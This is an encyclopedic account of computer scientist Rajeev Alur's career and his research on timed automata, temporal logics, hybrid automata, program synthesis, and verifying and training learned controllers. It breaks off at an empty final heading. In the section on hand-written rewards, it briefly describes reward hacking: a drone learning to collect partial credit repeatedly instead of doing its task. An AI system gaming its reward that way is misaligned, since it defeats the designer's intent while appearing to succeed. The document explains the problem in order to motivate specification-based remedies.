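# Rajeev Alur: career, research and work on trustworthy AI

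## Education, career, honours and students

Rajeev Alur (born 1966) is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. He works in formal methods, which use mathematics to specify what a computer system must do and prove that it does it. He is best known for timed automata, which he and David Dill of Stanford University introduced at the start of the 1990s to model systems whose correctness depends on timing. Since the late 2010s he has applied formal methods to systems with machine-learned parts, and in 2022 he became founding director of Penn's ASSET Center for trustworthy AI.

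Timed automata became the standard formal model for real-time systems. The journal paper on them has more than 10,000 citations, according to SIGACT's *2024 Knuth Prize*, the laudation for a major award in theoretical computer science. The model is of practical interest for software whose failure could cause an accident. In an interview for The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Two Penn Professors named Simons Investigators* (2013), Alur gave the example of collision avoidance in cars: "how do you model it, specify what it means for it to be correct".

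### The basic concepts

A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour a system must show. For an automatic gate at a railway crossing, one requirement is that the gate is down whenever a train is on the crossing. A gate that never opens would meet that requirement, so the specification must also require the gate to be open within thirty seconds after a train leaves, unless another train is on its way. Researchers usually write such requirements in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events in time.

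A model is a simplified mathematical description of the system. Here it might have three states for the train (far away, approaching, on the crossing) and four for the gate (up, lowering, down, rising), with rules for moving between them. It would also need bounds on the delays, perhaps that a train takes at least forty seconds to get from the sensor to the road and the gate takes at most fifteen seconds to come down.

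Model checking uses an algorithm to examine every behaviour of a model and determine whether it meets the specification. Alur (1998) described it as a practical tool for debugging embedded controllers and network protocols. An engineer who simulates a thousand trains at a railway crossing may never test one that reaches the sensor just as the gate starts to rise behind another train, but the algorithm covers that case. The result holds only for the model, though. If a real train covers the distance in thirty seconds and the model doesn't allow for that, the proof doesn't apply to the real crossing.

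Timing requirements are hard to check because there are infinitely many moments between any two, so an algorithm cannot try them all, and one that always finishes with the right answer may not exist. If one does, the question is called decidable. In *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, which first appeared in 1991, Alur, Feder and Henzinger showed that decidability can depend on small changes in the requirements. If engineers may write requirements such as "the gate starts to move exactly five seconds after the signal", no algorithm can always tell whether a set of requirements is consistent, meaning that at least one possible behaviour satisfies all of it. If they may ask only for a range, such as between 4.9 and 5.1 seconds, an algorithm exists. The tolerance can be as small as anyone likes, as long as it is not zero. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the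 length of the requirement.

The gate, with its sensor, motor and software, is a small cyber-physical system, in which software senses and controls a physical process. Cars and pacemakers are larger or more delicate examples. If a camera and a neural network trained on pictures of trains replace the track sensor, the crossing becomes a learning-enabled system, meaning that at least one component is trained on data rather than programmed by hand. No engineer wrote the network's rule for recognising a train, and nobody has a precise definition of "a picture of a train" to put in the specification.

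Engineers could also train the gate's controller. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a decision rule by trial and error, adjusting it to maximize reward. The designer might give a point for every car that gets across and subtract a thousand for a collision. Those numbers serve as the specification, and if the penalty is too small, the highest-scoring rule may allow an occasional crash.

### Education and posts

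Alur received his bachelor's degree in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur in 1987 and won the President of India Gold Medal for Academic Excellence, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Alur, 2025). He did his doctorate at Stanford under Dill and Zohar Manna, who had helped make temporal logic a practical language for reasoning about programs. He finished in August 1991 with a thesis called *Techniques for automatic verification of real-time systems*, which are systems that must produce correct results at the right time. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) gave the full account of the model from those years, a state diagram with real-valued clocks. The work on punctuality also dates from this period. Alur spent the summer of 1990 as an intern at IBM's Almaden laboratory in San Jose, where Tomás Feder, his co-author on that work, was employed.

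From September 1991 to June 1997, Alur was a member of technical staff in the Computing Sciences Research Center at Bell Laboratories in Murray Hill, New Jersey. There he and Robert Kurshan built Timed COSPAN, a model checker for real-time systems. A 1996 patent with Kurshan, Alon Itai and Mihalis Yannakakis covers its method of timing analysis. With Gerard Holzmann, Brian Kernighan and Doron Peled, he wrote an analyser for message sequence charts, which telecommunications engineers use to show who sends what to whom.

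He spent most of his last year at Bell Labs, from August 1996, as a visitor at the University of California, Berkeley, where Thomas Henzinger taught and Orna Kupferman was a postdoc. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, the three developed a logic for what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. A first version came out in 1997. In an interview with Könighofer (2023), *From Static to Runtime Verification*, Henzinger traced his long interest in games as a tool for verification to this paper and another he wrote at the same time.

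Alur joined Penn as an associate professor in July 1997 and kept a part-time post at Bell Labs until 2001. He received tenure in 1999, became a full professor in 2001 and has held the Zisman Family chair since July 2003. He twice chaired the computer science department's graduate group, and from 2009 to 2015 he was founding director of a master's programme in embedded systems, the computers built into other machines. He taught a course on computer-aided verification in his first term at Penn and was still teaching it in 2023. In spring 2024 he added a course on trustworthy machine learning. For the undergraduate course on automata, he and several colleagues built AutomataTutor, a program that grades exercises and explains the errors. According to his CV, more than five thousand students at over twenty universities use it.

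### Honours

Several of Alur's awards recognise one paper or one line of work, and he shared all of these with co-authors.

| Year | Award | Work | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | CAV (Computer-Aided Verification) Award, first ever given | Theory of real-time verification | David Dill |
| 2010 | Test-of-Time award, Symposium on Logic in Computer Science (LICS) | "Model checking for real-time systems" (1990) | Dill, Costas Courcoubetis |
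| 2016 | Alonzo Church Award, first ever given | Timed automata | Dill |
| 2021 | Influential Paper Award, International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems | "Alternating-time temporal logic" (2002) | Henzinger, Kupferman |
| 2021 | Test of Time Award, International Conference on Concurrency Theory | "Alternating refinement relations" (1998) | Henzinger, Kupferman, Moshe Vardi |
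| 2022 | Best paper, *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems* | "Verifying the safety of autonomous systems with neural network controllers" (2021) | Radoslav Ivanov and four others |
| 2024 | Test of Time Award, Embedded Systems Week | Paper on testing Simulink models (2008) | Aditya Kanade, S. Ramesh, K.C. Shashidhar |

Other honours are for his work as a whole. He became a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2007, of the engineers' institute IEEE in 2008, of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2016 and of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science in 2021. He had earlier received an early-career award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1998 and a Sloan fellowship in 1999. Penn Engineering's *Rajeev Alur* dates the NSF award to 2021, which cannot be right because he had been a full professor for twenty years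 by then.

The Simons Foundation named Alur a Simons Investigator in 2013, with $100,000 a year for research of his own choosing. The announced term was five years, but Alur told The Daily Pennsylvanian that the foundation would extend it to ten. He attributed the award to his long work on the reliability of cyber-physical systems.

Alur received the Knuth Prize in 2024. ACM's theory group (SIGACT) and an IEEE committee give the prize to one person each year, mainly for a sustained record of influential research, though textbooks and the mentoring of students also count, according to Penn CIS's *Rajeev Alur named 2024 Donald E. Knuth Prize winner*. In 2025, the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) gave him its annual award for his contributions to the "specification, analysis, verification, and synthesis of systems".

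Both prize citations cover work from timed automata in the early 1990s to program synthesis in the 2010s, and neither lists his research on machine learning. The only award on his CV for a paper about neural networks is the 2022 journal prize. His reputation among theorists therefore rests on the earlier models, and the two big prizes are not a judgment on his newer work. Alur chose a newer topic, specification-guided reinforcement learning, for his Knuth Prize lecture in Chicago in October 2024. In this approach, the designer specifies the task in logic instead of writing a reward by hand.

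### Building a field

In the 1990s, researchers who could prove properties of software and those who could design an engine controller mostly went to different conferences, and Alur helped bring them together. In 1995 he co-chaired a workshop on hybrid systems, which mix digital switching with continuous physical change. He later co-chaired the main embedded-software conference in 2003 and the main hybrid-systems conference in 2004. From 2005 to 2007 he chaired SIGBED, ACM's then new special interest group on embedded systems. SIGACT credits him with a crucial role in establishing cyber-physical systems as a discipline, and names Toyota and MathWorks, the maker of Simulink, among the companies that have accepted the field's formal methods. MIT Press published his textbook, *Principles of Cyber-Physical Systems*, in 2015, and Chinese and Korean editions followed in 2017 and 2019.

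He was also lead investigator of ExCAPE, a program synthesis project in the NSF's Expeditions in Computing programme, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rajeev Alur's Biography*. In program synthesis, the computer searches for code that meets a user's specification, whereas verification checks code already written. A core contribution of the project was syntax-guided synthesis, a shared way of posing synthesis problems that Alur and his collaborators published in 2013. It let research groups run their solvers on the same problems and compete in an annual contest, which Alur co-organised from 2014 to 2019. According to SIGACT, the research has since led to programming tools at Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft.

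The events he has organised recently reflect the change in his interests. In February 2025 he organised an NSF workshop on the science of safe AI, and in May he was general chair of the second Conference on Neurosymbolic Systems (NeuS) in Philadelphia. Neurosymbolic methods combine neural networks with logical rules. In 2026 he was general chair of the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), which brings the main meetings on logic in computer science together in one city every four years. It ran in Lisbon from 13 to 29 July, with ten conferences, 86 workshops and two summer schools. About 2,100 people from 70 countries came, and INESC-ID's *FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that this broke the attendance record set in Oxford in 2018. In a closing message, which Vardi (2026) circulated in *A message regarding FLoC and SIGLOG*, Alur emphasised that generative AI was making formal verification "viable at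 large scale", while formal methods were making AI systems more trustworthy.

### Students and postdocs

According to SIGACT, Alur had advised 45 doctoral students and postdocs by 2024. Of the eighteen postdocs listed on his January 2025 CV, fourteen hold university faculty posts. One is Parthasarathy Madhusudan, now at the University of Illinois, who worked with Alur to develop a theory of nested data such as program calls and returns. Another is George Pappas, a postdoc in 1999–2000, who became a professor at Penn and a regular co-author of Alur's.

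Four of Alur's doctoral students won the department's prize for the best thesis. Swarat Chaudhuri, who finished in 2007, also won ACM's national dissertation award in programming languages and teaches at the University of Texas at Austin. Loris D'Antoni, who graduated in 2015 and helped build AutomataTutor, moved from Wisconsin to the University of California, San Diego. Konstantinos Kallas won ACM's dissertation award in operating systems in 2024 and went to the University of California, Los Angeles. Franjo Ivancic works at Google.

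Three younger researchers contributed much to Alur's work on learned systems. Radoslav Ivanov, whom Alur supervised jointly with Pappas from 2018 to 2021, co-authored the prize-winning paper on neural network controllers and is now at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Suguman Bansal, a postdoc from 2020 to 2022 and now at Georgia Tech, worked with Alur on reinforcement learning from logical specifications. Kishor Jothimurugan, who received his doctorate in 2023 and joined the investment firm Two Sigma, also worked with him on this topic. Alur's profile at Penn CIS, his department, lists ten current doctoral students, some of whom he supervises jointly with machine-learning researchers such as Eric Wong and Osbert Bastani.

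## The mathematical models he introduced

### Timed automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between states as events occur. It is a common model of protocols and digital circuits, but it records only the order of events, not the time between them. Alur and Dill added clocks to it in *Automata For Modeling Real-Time Systems* (1990). SIGACT dates this paper to 1991 and the 1994 journal version to 1995.

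Most earlier models measured time in whole ticks. This keeps the mathematics simple, because a tick can count as one more event for an ordinary finite automaton. But the modeller must fix the length of a tick in advance, which limits the model's accuracy. Alur and Dill let events occur at any real-valued time, building on proposals that Dill and Harry Lewis of Harvard had made separately in 1989.

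A timed automaton has a finite set of states and a finite set of clocks, which start at zero and advance at the same rate. Each transition between states has a guard, a condition such as x < 2 that the clocks must satisfy for the automaton to take the transition. A guard can combine several comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but each comparison is between one clock and a fixed number. A transition can also reset some clocks to zero, so a clock shows the time since its last reset.

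In an example from the 1994 paper, Alur and Dill use two clocks, x and y, and four events that occur in the order a, b, c, d. Event a resets x, and c has the guard x < 1, so c must come less than one time unit after a. Event b resets y, and d has the guard y > 2, so d must come more than two units after b. The two delays overlap, so one clock is not enough. Suppose a happens at time 2, b at 2.7, c at 2.8 and d at 5. Then x is 0.8 at c and y is 2.3 at d, and both guards hold. If d had come at 4.5, y would have been only 1.8 and the automaton could not have taken the transition.

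### Regions

What a timed automaton can do next depends on its state and the exact reading of every clock. The readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many combinations even if the automaton has only two states. Alur and Dill solved this problem by grouping these combinations into finitely many regions. Two combinations belong to the same region if they satisfy the same guards, both now and as time passes.

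If an automaton has one clock and its guards use only whole numbers, the largest being 2, the clock's values fall into six regions: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. Readings of 0.3 and 0.8 satisfy the same guards, and both will reach 1 next, so the automaton has the same choices ahead of it, though it can make them at different times. Once the clock is past 2, its value doesn't matter until the next reset, because 2.1 and 2,000 satisfy the same guards. If some guards contain fractions, multiplying every constant by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers.

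With two clocks, it also matters which will reach a whole number first. If x reads 0.7 and y reads 0.3, the automaton can take a transition with the guard x = 1 and later one with the guard y = 1. If the readings are the other way round, y passes 1 before x gets there, and this sequence is impossible unless something resets y. Alur and Dill therefore put two combinations of readings in the same region if they meet three conditions:

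- Each clock has the same whole-number part in both, or is above its largest constant in both.
- The fractional parts of the clocks that are not above their largest constants come in the same order.
- The same clocks, again among those not above their largest constants, read exactly a whole number.

In their two-clock example, the largest constant is 2 for x and 1 for y. On a graph with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the boundaries are the lines x = 0, 1 and 2, y = 0 and 1, and a diagonal across each unit square. This gives 28 regions, made up of 6 corner points, 14 open line segments and 8 open areas.

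For n clocks, the number of regions is at most

n! × 2ⁿ × (2c₁ + 2) × (2c₂ + 2) × … × (2cₙ + 2),

where c₁ to cₙ are the largest constants for each clock. The factor n! allows for every order of the fractional parts and 2ⁿ for ties between them. Each factor 2c + 2 counts the regions of one clock on its own, which is six for a largest constant of 2. The bound is generous: for the two-clock example it gives 2 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 192.

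The algorithm next builds an ordinary finite automaton, the region automaton, whose states are pairs of an original state and a region. As time passes, both clocks advance equally, so the current point on the graph moves diagonally upwards through a predictable series of regions. If one of these regions satisfies a transition's guard, the region automaton gets a matching transition, and the resets determine the region where it ends. An ordinary graph search then finds every state that the timed automaton can reach. In one of Alur and Dill's examples, the region automaton shows that a transition requiring x < 1 can never happen, because x is always above 1 when the automaton reaches the state where that transition starts.

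The search must also rule out runs in which infinitely many events occur in a finite time, say at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, because no physical system behaves like that. Alur and Dill exclude such runs by accepting only paths on which every clock is infinitely often either at zero or above its largest constant.

### What an algorithm can decide

Alur and Dill also modeled an automatic gate at a railway crossing. A train sends a signal more than two minutes before it enters the crossing and leaves within five minutes of the signal. The controller orders the gate down exactly one minute after the signal, and the gate closes in less than a minute, so it is down before the train arrives. When the train leaves, the controller orders the gate up within a minute, and the gate takes one to two minutes to open, so it is open by minute eight. Since it was still open at minute one, it is closed for less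 than seven minutes, within the ten that the specification allows. Without the timing, the model would let a train onto the crossing before the gate was down.

A gate this simple can be checked without an algorithm, but the same questions arise for systems with dozens of components. The region construction shows that reachability is decidable for every timed automaton, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether the system can get into a given state, such as one with a train on the crossing and the gate up. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. The known algorithms need exponential time in the worst case. Alur and Dill proved the same hardness for clocks that count in whole numbers, so the difficulty does not come from real-valued time.

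Comparing two timed automata is much harder. An engineer might describe the system with one automaton and the permitted behaviour with another, and ask whether the second allows everything the first can do. This is the language inclusion problem, and it is undecidable for timed automata. The proof encodes the computations of a counter machine, a simple device that can compute anything a modern computer can. The machine's jth step occupies the interval from time j to time j + 1, and the number of events in the interval represents the value of a counter. Because time is continuous, the interval can hold any number of events. The encoding keeps a counter unchanged by requiring every event to have a matching event exactly one time unit later.

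A timed automaton cannot check that every event has a partner, because it would need a clock for each event, but it can guess an event that lacks one and confirm the guess with a single clock. Alur and Dill used this to build an automaton that accepts every sequence except the correct records of a certain kind of endless computation by a machine. The automaton accepts all sequences if and only if the machine has no such computation, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it has one.

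Inclusion becomes decidable again if the automaton for the specification is deterministic, meaning that for each event at most one transition is possible at any moment. The system can still be nondeterministic. Many practical requirements have deterministic automata, including both of those for the railway gate, but some do not, such as the requirement that two events somewhere in the sequence are exactly one time unit apart.

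Alur and Dill also considered extending the guards. Reachability remains decidable if guards can compare the difference between two clocks with a constant, but not if they can add clock readings together.

### Size and precision

An obvious objection to the method is that the number of regions grows very quickly. It increases with the size of the constants and the number of possible orderings of the clocks, and each added component multiplies the number of states. If an engineer specifies one delay in the two-clock example to the millisecond and the others in seconds, converting them all to whole numbers makes the largest constants 2,000 and 1,000. There are then more than two million corner points alone.

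Practical tools therefore avoid building the regions. UPPAAL, a model checker from the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg, works with zones, which are sets of clock readings defined by bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them. The zone "x from 0 to 2 and y from 0 to 1" covers 19 of the 28 regions in Alur and Dill's example. The same few bounds describe it whether time is measured in seconds or milliseconds. Zones don't change the worst case, but they make many real models small enough to check. The proof that an answer always exists still relies on the regions.

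Another objection is that the clocks are perfect, which allows designs that no hardware can follow. The clocks all run at exactly the same rate, and a guard such as x = 1 holds at a single instant. One automaton in the 1994 paper accepts sequences in which the gap between two events keeps shrinking, for example from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. It would accept nothing if events could happen only at multiples of some fixed interval, however small.

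The clocks in a timed automaton measure true time and do not represent hardware clocks, so an engineer can model an imprecise one-minute timer as a delay of anywhere from 59 to 61 seconds. This is enough for a component that already exists. But if the automaton is a design for a controller, real hardware has to carry out the guards, and tiny errors can add up over many cycles until the system reaches a state that perfect clocks would exclude. Researchers later studied whether a safety property still holds if the clocks or guards have some small error. Algorithms can check this too, but the guarantee holds only if the hardware stays within that error.

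### Real-time temporal logics

Writing a specification as an automaton is laborious. In parallel, Alur worked on temporal logics with explicit times, in which one can write directly that the gate must open within ten minutes of closing. The first of his papers on these logics, "A really temporal logic", appeared in 1989 with Henzinger as co-author. They showed that, with continuous time, no algorithm could decide whether a requirement in their logic was consistent.

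The next two logics avoided the problem in different ways. In 1990, Alur, Costas Courcoubetis and Dill developed TCTL, which adds time limits to statements about what happens in all possible futures or in at least one. Their algorithm uses the region construction to check a model against a requirement. MITL, which Alur developed with Feder and Henzinger in 1991, rules out exact delays. An algorithm can translate any MITL requirement into a timed automaton that accepts exactly the behaviours that satisfy it. This also avoids the undecidability of language inclusion, because one can translate the negation of the requirement instead and search for a behaviour that satisfies both the system and the negation. If there is none, the system meets the requirement.

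### Hybrid automata

Clocks can measure how long a heater has been on, but not how warm the room is. In *Hybrid Automata*, Alur, Courcoubetis, Henzinger and Pei-Hsin Ho replaced the clocks with variables that follow differential equations, which can differ from state to state. A thermostat, for instance, has two states. When the heater is off, the temperature falls at a rate that depends on how warm the room is, and when the heater is on, the temperature follows another equation. Guards switch the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22.

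Because of this added power, reachability is undecidable even for very restricted kinds of hybrid automata, so there can be no general counterpart to the region construction. The four authors gave two procedures for automata whose variables change at constant rates in each state. These procedures may run forever, but if they stop, their answer is correct, and they stopped on many of the examples the authors tried. They extended the theory with five co-authors from Grenoble, including Joseph Sifakis, in *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995).

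For variables that follow curves, tools usually over-approximate by analysing a simpler system that can do everything the real one can, and possibly more. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and the room cools at an hourly rate of a tenth of its temperature. Cooling from 22 to 18 degrees then takes 2.01 hours. Instead of solving the equation, a tool can use the fact that the rate always lies between 1.8 and 2.2 degrees per hour, so cooling takes between 1.82 and 2.22 hours. This proves that the heater is never off for more than 2.5 hours, but the estimate is too rough to prove a limit of 2.2 hours, which the real system meets. Splitting the temperature range at 20 degrees and bounding the rate separately in each half lowers the upper estimate to 2.11 hours, which proves the 2.2-hour limit.

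Checking an over-approximation can produce false alarms but cannot miss a real violation of a safety requirement. According to SIGACT, the standard modelling tools Simulink, Modelica and LabVIEW have adopted the concepts of hybrid automata. Researchers, including Alur, later used hybrid automata for systems with neural networks.

### Alternating-time temporal logic

Ordinary temporal logic describes what happens on every run of a system or on at least one, and neither is quite right if several agents make choices. For example, a processor may need to be able to get access to a memory cell at any time. Requiring only that it gets access on some run is too weak, because that run may depend on help from the other processors. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur and colleagues introduced, can express the requirement that the processor has a strategy that secures access whatever the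 others do. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in team A can together force φ to come true.

Their main example is again a railway crossing, with the train and the gate controller as players. The train can stay outside or ask to enter. The controller can then grant the request, refuse it or delay its decision. If the controller grants the request, the train can enter or turn away.

The algorithm works backwards to find the states from which the controller can keep the train out for good. It starts with all three states in which the train is outside, then discards the one where the train has permission to enter, because the train moves next and may enter. From either of the other two, the controller can stay within those two states by refusing permission, so the algorithm stops there. The controller can therefore guarantee that the train stays out only if it has not yet granted permission.

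For ATL, this method takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. But the model is usually exponentially larger than the description an engineer writes. ATL*, an extension of the logic, allows more complicated goals, such as "either the requests stop or grants keep coming", and checking them takes doubly exponential time. These times apply when every player sees the whole state of the system. Alur and colleagues found that model checking is in general undecidable, even for ATL, when players have only partial information. This is a serious limit for agents such as robots or companies, which rarely know everything about one another.

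### Nested words

Suppose every procedure in a program must release any lock it acquires before it returns. In between, it may call other procedures, which make calls and acquire locks of their own, to any depth. A finite automaton reading the program's events in order cannot track which return belongs to which call. A pushdown automaton can, because it stores unfinished calls on a stack, but language inclusion is undecidable for pushdown automata in general.

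Alur and Madhusudan found a class in between. A nested word is a sequence of events together with links from each call to its matching return. An automaton for nested words pushes one symbol onto its stack at a call, removes one at a return and leaves the stack alone otherwise, so the input alone determines the height of the stack. If two such automata read the same execution, their stacks have the same height, and a single automaton can simulate both. This class has two properties that timed automata lack. *Nested Words* explains that language inclusion is decidable for it and that deterministic automata are as powerful as nondeterministic ones.

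The two presented the model in 2004 as "visibly pushdown languages", recast it in terms of nested words in 2006 and published a unified version in 2009. Besides rules about locks, it can express security checks that depend on which procedures are still active. It also suits XML documents, whose opening and closing tags correspond to calls and returns. A program can use it to check a document while reading it from start to finish.

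Alur asked for an algorithm to determine when prior knowledge about the input, such as that all tags match, makes the stack unnecessary. Eryk Kopczynski proved in 2016 that no such algorithm exists.

### Syntax-guided synthesis

Syntax-guided synthesis is used to write programs rather than check them. Ten researchers from Penn, Berkeley and MIT, including Alur and Bodik, defined the problem in *Syntax-guided synthesis* (2013). The user supplies a logical specification of what the program must do and a grammar that defines which programs are allowed. The task is to find an allowed program that meets the specification for all inputs.

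In one of their examples, the goal is to find a function f of two whole numbers such that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x. If the grammar allows only sums of the inputs and constants, there is no solution. If it allows conditionals instead, "if x ≥ y then x, else y" works, which gives the maximum of the two numbers. The maximum plus one would also meet the specification, but this grammar has no addition. A grammar can also help users find faster programs. For example, a user who wants an efficient way to multiply two-by-two matrices can allow only programs with seven multiplications.

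A common search method is a loop between a learner, which proposes programs, and a solver, which checks them. For the function above, the learner might first propose x. The solver rejects it with the counterexample x = 0, y = 1, because f(0, 1) would be 0 and f(1, 0) would be 1. The learner keeps this case and can use it to discard y without calling the solver. The constant 1 passes this case, but the solver rejects it with x = 2, y = 0. The loop ends when the solver finds no counterexample, which proves that the program is correct for every input, or when the learner runs out of candidates.

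Alur and colleagues compared three kinds of learner. The enumerative learner tries expressions in order of size and uses the stored cases to prune the list. The symbolic learner turns the search into a logical formula for a solver. The stochastic learner starts from a random expression and makes small random edits. For all three, the solver provides the proof of correctness, so the learner does not have to be reliable.

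## Verifying and training systems that learn

A neural network controller's behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training, often thousands of them, so an engineer cannot read it line by line like a program. Alur and his co-authors at Penn have used formal methods to prove that a trained controller keeps its system safe. They have also used logic to state the task for a new controller, to direct training toward what the designer wants.

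### Neural networks as hybrid automata

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. By 2018, researchers had tools that could prove facts about a network in isolation, for example that a network steering a car never commands an angle of more than ten degrees for a given range of inputs. This does not prove that the car stays on the road, because each command moves the car, which changes the next sensor reading and so the next command. A safety proof has to account for this loop, and the tools could not handle the differential equations that describe the car's motion.

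*Verisig* (2018), by Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues including Alur, Pappas and Insup Lee, turned the network into a hybrid automaton as well, so that tools for hybrid automata could analyze the whole system. The method works for networks that use the sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), or the closely related hyperbolic tangent. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its slope at any point depends only on its height: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). It therefore solves a differential equation, and a hybrid automaton can represent it because the automaton's states contain differential equations.

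For a given weighted sum x, a variable g that starts at 0.5 and follows the equation dg/dt = x·g·(1 − g) equals σ(x) after one unit of time. If x is 2, for instance, g reaches 0.73 halfway through and 0.88 at the end. This time serves only the calculation, and the physical system's state does not change during it.

The automaton has one state for each layer of the network, plus a starting state. In each hidden layer's state, the variables for all its neurons evolve for one unit of time. The transition to the next layer computes the new weighted sums and resets each g to 0.5, and the last transition produces the command. The researchers then connect this automaton to one for the physical system and analyze the combination with Flow*, an existing tool that over-approximates the states a hybrid automaton can reach. The translation of the network is exact, so only Flow*'s analysis is approximate.

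Ivanov and colleagues also proved that it is decidable whether a network with one hidden layer can produce a given output, under mild conditions on its weights and inputs. The same holds for deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns the exponential function in number theory, is true. Neither result extends to the full loop, because reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable in general.

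One test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain momentum for the opposite one. Researchers usually count it as solved if the car averages a reward of at least 90 over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons would earn at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split the range into 13 intervals and succeeded for 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The proof failed for the leftmost interval, where they then found that a car starting at −0.6 earns only 88. An average over random trials could easily have hidden this. They also proved that a quadrotor in a simulated course stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path and so avoids the obstacles.

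### The racing car

The Mountain Car network has two inputs, position and speed. To find the limits of the method, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues chose a small racing car for *Case Study* (2019). The car has a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 1,081 directions, and a neural network converts these distances into a steering angle ten times a second. In their model, the car drives at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 metres per second, along hallways joined by right-angle turns. The researchers wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of a hallway never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall in the next seven seconds, which is long enough to take one corner.

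They trained 16 networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and used only a fraction of the lidar's rays. For the proofs, they divided the starting range into slices, mostly 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide, and ran Verisig on each slice.

| Rays | Networks | Networks verified | Average time per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 7 | 1.0 to 2.4 hours |
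| 41 | 2 | None completely; one for 98 of 100 slices | 3.3 hours |
| 61 | 2 | None | Stopped after 10 hours |

The complete proofs cover networks that use 2% of the lidar's rays. About a tenth of the computing time went to the network, and the rest went to the model of the car and its lidar. Near a corner, if the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the tool must analyze each case separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

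The researchers then tested the 12 networks with 21 rays on the real car in a hallway of the same dimensions. Each network drove ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. Covering the surfaces raised the number of runs without a crash from 76 to 109 out of 120. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, the lidar registers open space where there is a wall. With the surfaces exposed, one verified network crashed in all ten runs and another crashed in eight. The proofs for these two networks were correct for the model, in which every ray measures the right distance.

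Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the real hallway resembles the model, but their counts don't clearly show this. With the surfaces covered, the seven verified networks drove safely in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the other five in 45 of 50 (90%). The tool had failed to complete a proof for those five, so they weren't necessarily unsafe. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm made more difference than the proof. The TD3 networks drove safely in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60.

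In simulation, removing five rays near the corner produced much the same crashes, so engineers can include this fault in a model. But the researchers could not train a network that withstood the fault.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The racing car's networks learned from a reward the researchers wrote by hand. It gave ten points for every step without a crash, and deducted some for sharp steering and 100 for a crash. Such rewards are hard to get right for longer tasks. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of a drone that must fly to a location, take a photograph and return to its owner without hitting a building or running out of battery.

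As with the railway gate, the penalty for a collision must be large enough. The drone's position also doesn't show whether it has already been to q, so the drone may need to make opposite moves from the same position. If the only reward comes at the end, a learner that starts with random moves may never earn it. Designers therefore add partial credit for intermediate goals, but then the drone may learn to collect the credit for q over and over instead of flying home. Learning to score well without doing the task is called reward hacking.

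In specification-guided reinforcement learning, software derives the reward from the designer's logical specification. Alur lectured on the subject in Mumbai and Berkeley in 2024 before giving his Knuth Prize lecture on it. The language he developed with Jothimurugan and Bastani, SPECTRL, has four constructions:

- "achieve b" means reaching a state in which condition b holds.
- "φ ensuring b" means completing task φ while b holds throughout.
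- "φ₁; φ₂" means completing φ₁ and then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" means completing either task.

The drone's task is then "achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)", where O is the building.

A compiler turns the specification into a task monitor, an automaton that records which subtasks are complete and how well the drone has respected the constraints. The policy, or decision rule, receives the monitor's state along with the drone's position, which solves the memory problem. For partial credit, the compiler scores "reach q" as 1 minus the distance to q and "avoid O" as the distance from O. A combination receives the lowest score among its parts, so fast progress cannot make up for a collision. The monitor never returns to an earlier state, so repeating a subtask earns nothing.

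Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on seven tasks for a simulated robot, which had 40 steps to complete each one. They compared it with TLTL, which also derives rewards from temporal logic but has no monitor, and with CCE, a method for learning under constraints. SPECTRL learned policies that succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task, although on each of the two longest tasks, one of the five training runs fell short. TLTL and CCE did poorly on the three tasks that required memory. In one of these, the robot starts at (5, 0), goes up to (5, 10), returns to (5, 0) and then goes right to (10, 0). The correct move at (5, 0) depends on whether the robot has already been to (5, 10), so a policy based only on the current position cannot determine which move is correct.

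### Planning a route through subtasks

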